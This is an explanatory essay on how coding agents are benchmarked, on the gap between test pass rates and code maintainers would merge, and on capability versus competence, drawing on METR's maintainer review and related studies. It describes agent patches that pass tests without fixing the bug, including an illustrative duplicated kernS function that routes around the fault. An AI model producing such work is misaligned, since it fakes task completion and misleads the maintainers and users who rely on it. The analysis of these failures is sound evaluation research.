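# Capability without competence: AI models that score well on tests but fail at practical, maintainable work

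## How coding agents are tested, and what software work involves

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming tasks by reading a software project's files, running commands and editing the code, often over many steps. Researchers and AI companies compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most benchmarks score an agent by running automated tests on its code. Scores have risen quickly, but code can pass every test and still be something a project's maintainers would reject, or would regret accepting a year later. People disagree about how wide the gap is between test scores and acceptable work, and whether it comes from the AI models or from how people test them.

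### From a bug report to a patch

A coding agent is built around a language model, a system trained on a great deal of text and code that produces text in reply to text. The model cannot open a file or start a program on its own, so the software around it, called the harness (or sometimes the scaffold), does that. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

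SymPy is a free algebra library for the programming language Python. One of its functions, kernS, converts a formula typed as text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that kernS crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" and included the error message, which showed that the program had tried to read the variable kern before giving it a value.

An agent's run on this report might go as follows. The harness puts together a prompt, the text that the model will receive, from general instructions, a list of available tools (one of which runs commands on the computer), the location of the working folder and the user's report. The model replies with a request to search the project for "kernS". The harness runs the search, appends the result to the prompt and sends it all back. The model then requests the file that contains the function, followed by a run of the user's example, which crashes as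 the user described. It then requests an edit that gives the variable a value and a second run of the example, which now works. The loop stops when the model sends the user an ordinary message instead of another request. A single turn can involve hundreds of these requests, Bolin notes, and since each one lengthens the prompt, the harness also has to condense the record before it exceeds the model's length limit.

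A test result measures the model and harness together, because the model depends on the harness for everything it does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines agent evaluation the same way. The choice of harness can have a large effect on the score. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one.

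The agent produces a patch, which is a list of lines to remove from the code and lines to add. Software projects keep their code in a repository, which holds the files and the history of changes to them. Usually, the author of a patch submits it to the project as a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads it, may ask for changes, and then either rejects it or merges it into the project.

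### How a benchmark scores the repair

SymPy's developers fixed the kernS crash long ago, and the report is now a task in SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for coding agents. All of the benchmark's tasks come from finished repairs like this one. For each task, the benchmark's creators used the merged pull request to collect the repository as it stood just before the fix, the text of the report, the human repair (known as the gold patch) and the tests that the developers had added or changed with it. According to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the agent receives the old repository and the report but cannot see the gold patch or the tests.

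A test here is a few lines of code that run part of the program and check the result. The test for kernS checks that the function turns the text from the report into the expression 2*x/(x-1). It is called a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the old code, where the function crashes, and passes on correctly repaired code. A second group, the pass-to-pass tests, checks that what worked before still works, so that a repair that breaks something else is rejected.

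Once the agent has finished, a separate program, the evaluation harness, applies the patch to the old repository and runs both groups of tests. The task counts as resolved if every test passes and as a failure otherwise, with no partial credit. The patch doesn't have to resemble the gold patch, and nobody reads it. The published score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

Anthropic gives good reasons for grading this way, since tests of this sort are fast, cheap, objective and reproducible. But "resolved" then means only that the benchmark accepted the run. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) points out that this does not establish that maintainers would accept the patch, or that the tests cover all the behaviour that matters.

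### What is in SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench dates from 2023 and had many faulty tasks. OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of its tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and it was discarded if any of them raised a serious objection. The usual objections were that the issue report left the problem unclear or that the tests would reject correct solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the final 500 from the rest.

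Those 500 tasks are spread unevenly across 12 Python projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 46% of them. The five largest projects supply over 80%, by Brand and Denain's count. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests, and 4% are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Most of the tasks are small. The developers who screened the set judged that an experienced engineer who knew the project would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They estimated more than four hours for only three tasks. The human-written fixes for the under-15-minute tasks changed five lines on average.

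The time estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain mention a small trial by the research group METR, in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to complete four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" group. But the number of changed lines also suggests that the tasks are small, as does the way they were selected. Pull requests that come with their own tests tend to be small, isolated fixes, and the screening then removed vague reports, including some that an engineer could have clarified by asking. Brand and Denain still consider the benchmark far more realistic than earlier programming puzzles. They think a very high score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects by itself.

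OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and by February 2026 the best result was 80.9%. That same month, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining tasks had defective tests, and some of the answers had appeared in models' training data. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its own results on the benchmark, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

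The benchmarks that succeeded SWE-bench Verified have harder tasks, but most still report a pass rate. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports released with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the leading models of October 2026. The reports included nine coding benchmarks, none of which was SWE-bench Verified. Eight had enough documentation to analyse, and seven of those report a pass rate.

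### What else the job includes

Textbooks divide software work into phases in which engineers establish the requirements, design a solution, write the code, test it, and then maintain it for as long as people use it. A SWE-bench-style task falls in the middle of that sequence. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes work at companies as starting earlier than such a task, with incomplete requirements, and ending later, after security review, release, monitoring and upkeep.

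Finding out what someone wants is a larger part of software work than outsiders tend to expect. The kernS report was excellent, with an example that anyone could run. *RealSWE* (2026) compares 718 requests that users typed to coding agents with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. It found that 88% of the real requests gave little beyond the problem or wish, along the lines of "Server crashes on empty input, fix it," compared with only 7% of the benchmark descriptions. Someone who receives such a request has to work out which server it means, what counts as empty, and whether the right response is an error message or a default value.

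A change must also follow the project's conventions about where things go, how to name them, and which existing helper functions to use instead of writing new ones. Some conventions apply to the whole repository and are easy to pick up, while others apply only to one part of it. Before the merge, another developer reviews the patch to check whether it does what was requested, whether it touches anything it should have left alone, and whether the next person will be able to understand it. Engineers spend time both reviewing other people's patches and responding to reviews of their own.

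Maintenance is the longest stage of software work. Maintainability is how easily people can understand code, correct it and extend it later, and those people are often not the ones who wrote it. Suppose a shop's software has the sales tax rate typed into forty different places. It charges customers the same amount as a version that stores the rate once, so a test of today's prices would give the same result for both. But when the rate changes, a developer working on the first version has to find all forty places and might miss some, while the second version needs only one edit. Some researchers therefore judge maintainability by whether later changes succeed. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) takes code that a person or an agent has already changed once, has an agent make a second change on top, and counts how often the second change succeeds.

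### How much of this the benchmarks cover

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective*, sorted 178 benchmarks for code-writing models by development phase. About 61% cover writing code, 5% requirements and 3% design. Some benchmarks cover maintenance, including SWE-bench under this classification, but most of these test unconnected repairs and leave out how software changes over time. The count gives a one-line exercise the same weight as a benchmark that every AI company reports, so it shows only roughly where researchers have put their effort.

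Developers ask coding agents for a wider mix of work than benchmarks test. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) examined 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent inside JetBrains programming tools. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but they made up well under half of developers' messages in sessions with at least three such messages. The rest were requests to explain code, plan a change, review something, tidy up or run a command. A language model classified the messages, and three such models agreed on only 76.1% of the labels, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap from 93.8% is too large for that to matter much. The mix also varied between groups of users. This difference in form does not prove that benchmark scores are too high. When Slinko and colleagues split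 700 benchmark tasks into several successive messages, the cost of a run roughly doubled, but the share of tasks resolved showed no consistent change. However, the messages still contained every original requirement, so the experiment did not reproduce the situation of an engineer who has been told almost nothing.

Benchmarks test work with other people even less. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched benchmark tasks to 41 kinds of work activity drawn from a US government database of occupations. SWE-bench touched 17.1% of them and SWE-bench Pro 29.3%. The list covers every occupation, so no programmer needs all 41. But most jobs involve dealing with other people, and the benchmarks largely left this out. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to convenience, since researchers favour work whose results they can check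 automatically. This fits the remark by Slinko and colleagues that nobody yet has a clear way to verify a plan or a code review by machine.

Newer benchmarks have begun to fill some of the gaps:

- Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, set 284 tasks in answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring. Besides running tests, they have a language model check each result against a list of criteria written by experts.
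- FrontierCode, one of the nine benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues examined, consists of 150 tasks written by the maintainers of the projects concerned. Its criteria include whether a patch keeps to its task and follows the project's conventions.
- *SWE-Cycle* (2026) adds two jobs that the usual design does in advance for the agent, namely setting up the project so that it runs and writing the tests.
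- *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) hands over requirements in stages, and the code must satisfy the earlier ones at every later stage.

These benchmarks also cover conventions, tidiness and, to a degree, change over time. They use a language model to judge what tests cannot, and Berndt and colleagues want more evidence that its judgements track the quality they are meant to capture. Without calling any benchmark invalid, they argue that a good pass rate is evidence of skill at implementing a described change, but does not establish that an agent can understand requirements, design or maintain a system, or review code.

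### A patch that passes and goes back

The kernS crash can illustrate the difference. An agent might respond to the bug report by copying all of kernS into a second function, kernS_safe, and fixing the fault only in the copy. It might then add a line at the top of the original that sends any formula containing a division sign to the copy. The patch might also import an outside module that the agent tried but no longer uses.

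The fail-to-pass test succeeds because "(2*x)/(x-1)" contains a division sign and so goes to the repaired code. The pass-to-pass tests also succeed because the copy behaves like the original wherever the original worked. The patch counts as "resolved" and raises the published percentage as much as the best possible repair would.

A reviewer at SymPy would send it back. The faulty line is still in the original function, which still crashes on a formula that reaches it without a division sign, and another user will soon report that. The original function only needed to give kern a value before reading it. The project now has two nearly identical functions, and whoever improves one has to know about the other and make the same change there. Later readers won't be able to tell whether anything depends on the unused module.

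## Capability, performance and competence

The agent that copied kernS into a second function might have repaired the original on another attempt, or if its prompt had included SymPy's advice to contributors. One bad patch leaves open what an agent can do, and one good patch leaves open how often it would do it again. Three terms keep these questions apart:

- Performance is what a model does on a given occasion, such as one benchmark run.
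- Capability is what a model can do under some conditions, if people prompt and equip it well.
- Competence is the dependable ability to do a kind of work to the standard its users need, across the varied conditions in which that work arises.

### What a system knows and what it does

The linguist Noam Chomsky first distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it, in the 1960s. English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" although they know that the past tense is "swam". They also get lost in sentences like "the cat that the dog that my neighbour owns chased ran away", which follows the same rules as shorter sentences they understand easily. They know the rules but make these mistakes because their memory and attention are limited. An English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, by contrast, lacks knowledge of the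 language.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should judge machines' abilities the way psychologists already judge those of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they may simply have poor control of their hands. So psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The infants looked longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected things to fall. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't speak English, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that he lacked the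 ability than his inability to speak would have been.

Some machine errors may partly reflect the constraints of the test. Some image-recognition programs label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but they must choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague put people under the same restriction, their choices agreed with the program's more often than chance would predict. Other failures are harder to attribute to the test. Nine networks of the same general type were trained to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all of them remained at or near chance.

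Chomsky's "competence" is closer to what AI researchers call capability than to the everyday sense of the word. An electrician who knows every wiring rule but regularly forgets to switch off the current is competent in Chomsky's sense, but not in the everyday one. The definition of competence above follows the everyday sense because it matters more to a maintainer who has to maintain the patched code.

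### How failure can hide a capability

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and feedback that people use to bring out what a model can do. Poor elicitation can make a model look much weaker than it is. Anyone who saw only GPT-4's SWE-bench score with an early harness would have concluded that the model could hardly fix a bug.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) formally defines capability using a model's average score over a range of questions and prompts. The model has the capability if this average stays well above a baseline and small changes in wording make little difference. The paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training to acquire it. This definition is stricter than judging a model by its best available prompt, because a model that succeeds with one prompt in a hundred would not reach the required average.

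A latent capability is easy to confuse with an absent one. Firestone describes networks that classified a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant because they went by texture and ignored shape. Such networks answered "cat" after researchers trained them on pictures in which only shape was informative. Firestone takes this to show that the networks could always use shape but had never needed to in their earlier environment. On the stricter definition, the capability was absent until the training created it. The difference matters to a company choosing an agent because it can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon but usually can't retrain the model.

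A single failure is weak evidence about whether a model has a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists some causes other than a lack of capability, such as an unlucky run, an ambiguous question or a grading program that misreads the answer. Repeated failures under good conditions are stronger evidence, as they were with Nim. But no one can try every prompt and every tool, so the evidence that a model lacks a capability can be strong but never conclusive.

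### What competence adds

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a certain kind of task, and each attempt is independent. In five attempts it will succeed at least once 99.97% of the time, which is ample proof of capability, but it will succeed in all five only 33% of the time. The agent will satisfy someone who can run it five times and recognise the good result, but it will usually fail at least once for someone who gives it five different jobs and relies on all of them.

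Competence also depends on the standard that users of the work set. Ugly code is acceptable in a script that someone will run once and delete, but not in a library function that thousands of programs depend on. The same agent can therefore be competent at one kind of programming and incompetent at another without any change in its capabilities.

The demand for varied conditions is harder to define, and it raises the question of how much skill at known tasks should count. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) separates skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and equates intelligence with the latter. Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's score by building in their own knowledge of the task or supplying vast amounts of training data, without helping the system with anything new. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota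 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people below champion level found ways to beat it reliably within days.

Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task, exactly as specified, is the whole goal. A chess program only has to play chess, but a coding agent has to work in unfamiliar projects, where some conventions may be only a week old. Competence at software work must therefore include some ability to learn how things are done in a new project. It doesn't require intelligence in Chollet's sense, because an agent that learned slowly could still be competent if its training had been broad enough. An agent that learned quickly could also be incompetent for its first month.

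Chollet's own benchmark, ARC, also shows how hard it is to test for the ability to learn. It is a collection of abstract puzzles that people find easy and that rote learning should not help solve. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), ARC risks measuring aptitude at that class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Any test faces a similar risk, and the criticism does not undermine Chollet's distinction.

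### Four hard cases

A student who copies from a hidden answer key performs perfectly on an exam but may have no competence. Whether the student has the capability is less clear, because the definition of capability allows for good equipment, and an answer key is a kind of equipment. A sensible rule is to count only help that would also be available on the job. Engineers have manuals, search tools and a way to run tests, so an agent that uses them is showing what it can do. An agent that finds a copy of the gold patch shows only that it can copy, since engineers don't have the finished repair before they start.

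Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. He was right so often, and with so many questioners, that luck couldn't explain it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of his sight. Questioners tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he had learned to stop when they relaxed. More questions of the ordinary kind wouldn't have revealed this, so Pfungst had to find a condition in which arithmetic and watching people led to different answers. The varied conditions in the definition of competence need to include some in which the skill and a shortcut produce different results, or testers could mistake the shortcut for the skill.

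In the 1980s, the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, using the example of a machine that looks up a stored right response to every question anyone could ask. Chollet describes a more modest machine, a table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited data, he writes, this would be enough to "solve" any video game. Whether or not such a machine is intelligent, it is competent within its set of situations, because it dependably does what its users need and they have no reason to care how. But software work has no fixed set of situations. Next year's changes depend on requests that users haven't made yet, to code that engineers haven't written yet. A table that held the answer to every SWE-bench task would score 100% on the benchmark but be of no use for fixing new bugs.

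The case closest to ordinary work is an agent that succeeds only after one comment from a reviewer. Suppose the agent submits the patch with the duplicate kernS function, a reviewer comments, and the agent then produces a good repair. Its first performance was a failure, but it has the capability, since review is a normal part of the job. Its competence depends on what the reviewer had to supply. If the comment was "This still crashes on some formulas without a division sign," the agent could have found the problem itself by trying more examples, and it still had to work out the repair. If the comment was "Delete the copy and give kern a value at the top of the original function," the reviewer had already diagnosed the problem and designed the repair, and the agent only had to make the edit.

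This case is relevant to a common complaint that benchmarks allow one attempt and no conversation. The complaint is fair as far as capability goes, since human engineers sometimes need review comments too. A team that already reviews every patch might find the agent and reviewer competent together, provided that the reviews take less time than writing the code would. The same agent would not be competent working overnight with nobody to correct it.

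### What a test measures

Researchers cannot measure a capability directly, the way a tape measure shows height. They can only estimate it from indicators such as test scores, which is why *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls it a construct, a term from the social sciences. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

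In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task that stands in for the phenomenon, and the metric that scores the task. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether each answer matches exactly. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but are less comfortable with treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning, because that is a broader claim based on the same test.

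Several kinds of evidence bear on construct validity. A test's tasks should cover the important parts of the ability and resemble the settings in which people will use it. Scores should predict later results, and they should agree more closely with scores on other tests of the same ability than with scores on tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, appears to fail on that last point. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The ranking of models by accuracy on BBQ followed their ranking on reasoning tests more closely than their ranking on other tests of bias.

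Benchmark designers have often neglected to check that their tests measure what they are meant to. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences up to 2024, and only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of this. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately.

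Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) applied the same checklist to SWE-bench Verified in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They point out that people usually report its scores without a margin of error or an analysis of the failures. They still consider it a valuable benchmark, but object to treating it as a measure of general coding ability.

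### Why exams say more about people

A job applicant who can repair an unfamiliar library in half an hour has probably been programming for years, and in that time will also have learned to ask what a vague request means, accept review comments and remember what broke the last time. An employer can therefore learn a good deal from testing only the repair, because people who can do it usually have the other skills too.

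Chollet uses chess to explain why skill at one task is evidence of general ability in a person but not necessarily in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using general abilities that will also help with other tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through possible moves, a method useful only for similar board games. Chollet also compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who do well at one sport tend to do well at others because they use the same heart and lungs for all of them. A motorcycle is faster than any sprinter, but its speed is not evidence that it can do other sports, such as swimming.

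Language models are far less narrow than Deep Blue, but abilities that go together in people need not go together in a model, and researchers have to find out which ones do. Bean and colleagues give a small example from AIME, an American mathematics competition that AI companies often use as a benchmark. It forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A student who does well can also multiply awkward numbers, given time and paper. Language models have struggled with larger numbers, a weakness that their AIME scores would not have revealed.

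Assessments of competence can also be unfair to AI models. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. Human engineers also misread requests, leave unused code behind and submit patches that maintainers reject. The fair standard for an agent is the work competent engineers actually deliver, which often falls somewhat short of textbook practice.

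### Separating a model's ability from the choice of questions

Even a valid test's score depends on how many hard questions it contains. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, designed a method called ADeLe to get around this problem. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the question is. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

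Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 models. For each model and each scale, they plotted the success rate against the level of demand and fitted a curve. They define the model's ability as the level at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Unlike performance, which depends on both the model and the set of questions, ability is a property of the model alone. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of some 3,800 questions that mainly demanded knowledge of the natural sciences, and its ability on that scale was 4.3. If someone repeated the 699 hardest of those questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its chance of success at each level of demand wouldn't have changed.

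A model's levels on the 18 abilities form a profile that one can compare with the demands of a new task. In a simplified example with four abilities, a model with levels (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a task that demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the task requires level 4 in the second ability and the model has only level 2. Zhou and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict success from the demands. Given one question that a model had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For questions from benchmarks left out of the predictor's training, the figure was 75%.

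The scales also help explain why studies of "reasoning" in AI disagree. Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the work, reports in *ADeLe* that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another because the second is more demanding. Some benchmarks also require many abilities that their names don't suggest. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning required considerable ability on nearly every other scale.

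An ability profile is not yet a measure of competence. It defines ability at a 50% chance of success, a convenient point on a curve, but few employers would accept that rate as a standard of work. The questions were also text with answers that a program could grade, and few required a model to act over many steps, as a coding agent does.

### From a score to a job

Claims about models tend to become broader as people repeat them. Shibaev and colleagues call the difference between what a benchmark measured and what people say about it the "meaning gap". In one example they trace, the developers of Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese model, reported its results on eight coding-related tasks, five of which resembled SWE-bench, and described them as exceptional performance in coding. A blog post by another company then cited the model's 67% on SWE-bench as a sign that Chinese models were "winning".

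To get from "this model scores well" to "this model can do the work", one needs four premises:

1. The grading captures what counts as good work. A set of tests can accept a patch that no maintainer would want, as with the duplicate kernS function. It can also reject a good patch because the patch solves the problem in a way the tests didn't allow for.
2. The tested task resembles the job. An agent might be excellent at small repairs with clear instructions, while the job consists mostly of vague requests and long projects. Then even perfect grading would measure the wrong thing.
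3. The model earned its score through the skill in question. It might instead have met the answers in its training data, or found a shortcut that works only on the test. Clever Hans gave correct answers to real arithmetic questions, so the grading and the task were both fine, and the inference failed here.
4. The skill carries over to other tasks. A model may really be able to fix bugs in Django and yet be no better at writing new features, or at fixing bugs in a language it rarely met in training. A claim about software work in general needs the skill to reach that far.

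A conclusion can be true even if the premise supporting it is false. A student with a hidden answer key may still know the subject well. Similarly, if a benchmark's answers have leaked, a model's score is poor evidence of its ability, and evaluators still have to find out what the model can do.

A score can be good evidence even when all four premises hold only roughly, especially when the differences are large. Despite their criticism, Shibaev and colleagues accept that a large and consistent gap between two models is often reasonable shorthand for a difference in capability. A model that resolves 80% of a benchmark's tasks is very likely better at programming than one that resolves 5%, particularly since Desai and colleagues found that models that rank high on one capability benchmark tend to rank high on others. A low score can be informative too. If an agent has good tools and a good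 prompt and still can't repair small, clearly described faults, there is little reason to trust it with large, vague ones.

Many grading errors also leave the ranking of models unchanged. Suppose that two models score 80% and 30%, and that maintainers would reject a third of the passing patches from each. The share of tasks with an acceptable patch drops to about 53% and 20%, and the first model is still far ahead. This reasoning assumes that the errors affect both models about equally, and it doesn't apply to gaps of one or two points. A ranking is enough for a company choosing between two agents, but a company deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised also needs to know how good the better one is.

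## Work that passes the tests but is not accepted

The most direct way to check whether a benchmark's tests capture good work is to ask the project's maintainers whether they would merge the patches that passed. The research group METR did this in its March 2026 study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the evidence on current models comes mainly from benchmarks designed to grade acceptability themselves.

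### Asking the maintainers

METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects that supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 AI-generated patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged long ago. The AI patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

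METR put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood at the time, on GitHub, where the maintainers normally review code. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far the patch had got towards something they could merge. METR asked them to review as they would in real life, with two exceptions that favoured the agents. It asked the maintainers not to demand new tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any, and it deleted debugging files the agents had left behind.

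METR counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. To check whether the tests often failed good patches, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches, covering 27 tasks. They found valid patches for only one task.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had merged all of them. It therefore makes little sense to expect them to accept 100% of an agent's patches. Most of the rejected human patches were probably close calls, because the maintainers rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to being mergeable.

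METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%, so they accepted the model's patches half as often as the merged human patches. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score, or 24.2 points below after the adjustment. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that the maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So the maintainers rejected about 60% of the patches that had passed, or about 42% after the adjustment. METR describes the adjusted rejection rate as "roughly half".

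METR also expressed the gap in terms of how long tasks take a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on tasks that take about 50 minutes, but it had an even chance of having its work accepted only on tasks that take about 8 minutes. These estimates are rough because few tasks in the benchmark are very short or very long.

Dividing by 68% gives the right answer if maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. None of these assumptions is certain. The 68% comes from only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also accept some bad patches. If they accept one in ten, the share of test-passing patches that are good falls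 from about 58% to about 50%, and the adjusted scores overstate the models' performance.

A bias against AI would have the opposite effect. The maintainers weren't told who had written each patch, but METR concedes that they might have recognised a human patch from their project's history, or guessed from the style that an AI had written one. Such a guess could have influenced their decisions, since most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they trust AI-written pull requests less at the outset. But the bias would have to be very strong to account for the whole gap, with maintainers rejecting about 60% of good AI patches and only 32% of good human ones.

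Because this study hid who wrote the code, it is more informative than the rate at which projects normally merge agents' pull requests. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers usually give no reason when they close or flag a contribution as "AI slop", their term for low-quality generated work. The reasons they do give range from code that doesn't build to a feeling that it looks like AI. Maintainers can also be too generous in what they merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to speed up slow code and found no sign that fixes with a test were more likely to be merged. For most of the merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they didn't show that the fix had worked.

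### Unfixed bugs and poor style

METR's maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch. "Core functionality" meant the patch didn't fix the problem or had bugs of its own. "Breaks other code" meant it damaged something else in the project. "Code quality" covered patches that were long-winded, ignored the project's standards or had similar faults.

The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 gained few extra acceptances, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models, although 61 of its patches passed the tests, about the same as for Claude Opus 4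 (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63).

When a patch passes the tests but leaves the bug in place, the agent hasn't done the job, and the tests have failed to detect the one thing they were supposed to check. Better tests would catch such patches, which would narrow the gap between scores and acceptance by lowering the scores.

Rejections for code quality are harder to interpret. The agent has shown a real ability to find and repair the fault, but the code doesn't meet its users' standards. Sometimes the shortfall is trivial, such as spacing that a formatting program could correct in a second. In other cases it will cause problems for the project later.

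*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a more serious case. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through one new function, LOG_WARNING, which adds "warning:" and prints the message to the error output. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. Users see the same text either way, so a test of the program's current output could not detect the problem. But if a developer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will end up there. The maintainer who designed the task treats this as a reason to reject the patch. It is more than a matter of taste, because the purpose of the task was to handle all warnings in one place.

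### An earlier study with larger patches

METR had tried a smaller version of the experiment in August 2025. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The human patches changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 for the SWE-bench Verified tasks in the later study.

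The agent passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other quality problems. In one of the four, the reviewers thought the main function was wrong even though it passed the tests.

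One of the tasks was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The human author had written 26 tests for it, and METR judged that the agent's function did the same thing as the human's. But the agent had not used an existing stdlib-js function that did part of the work, had added unnecessary checks, and had skimped on tests and documentation by the project's standards. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes. The average estimate for the four patches that passed was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the tasks.

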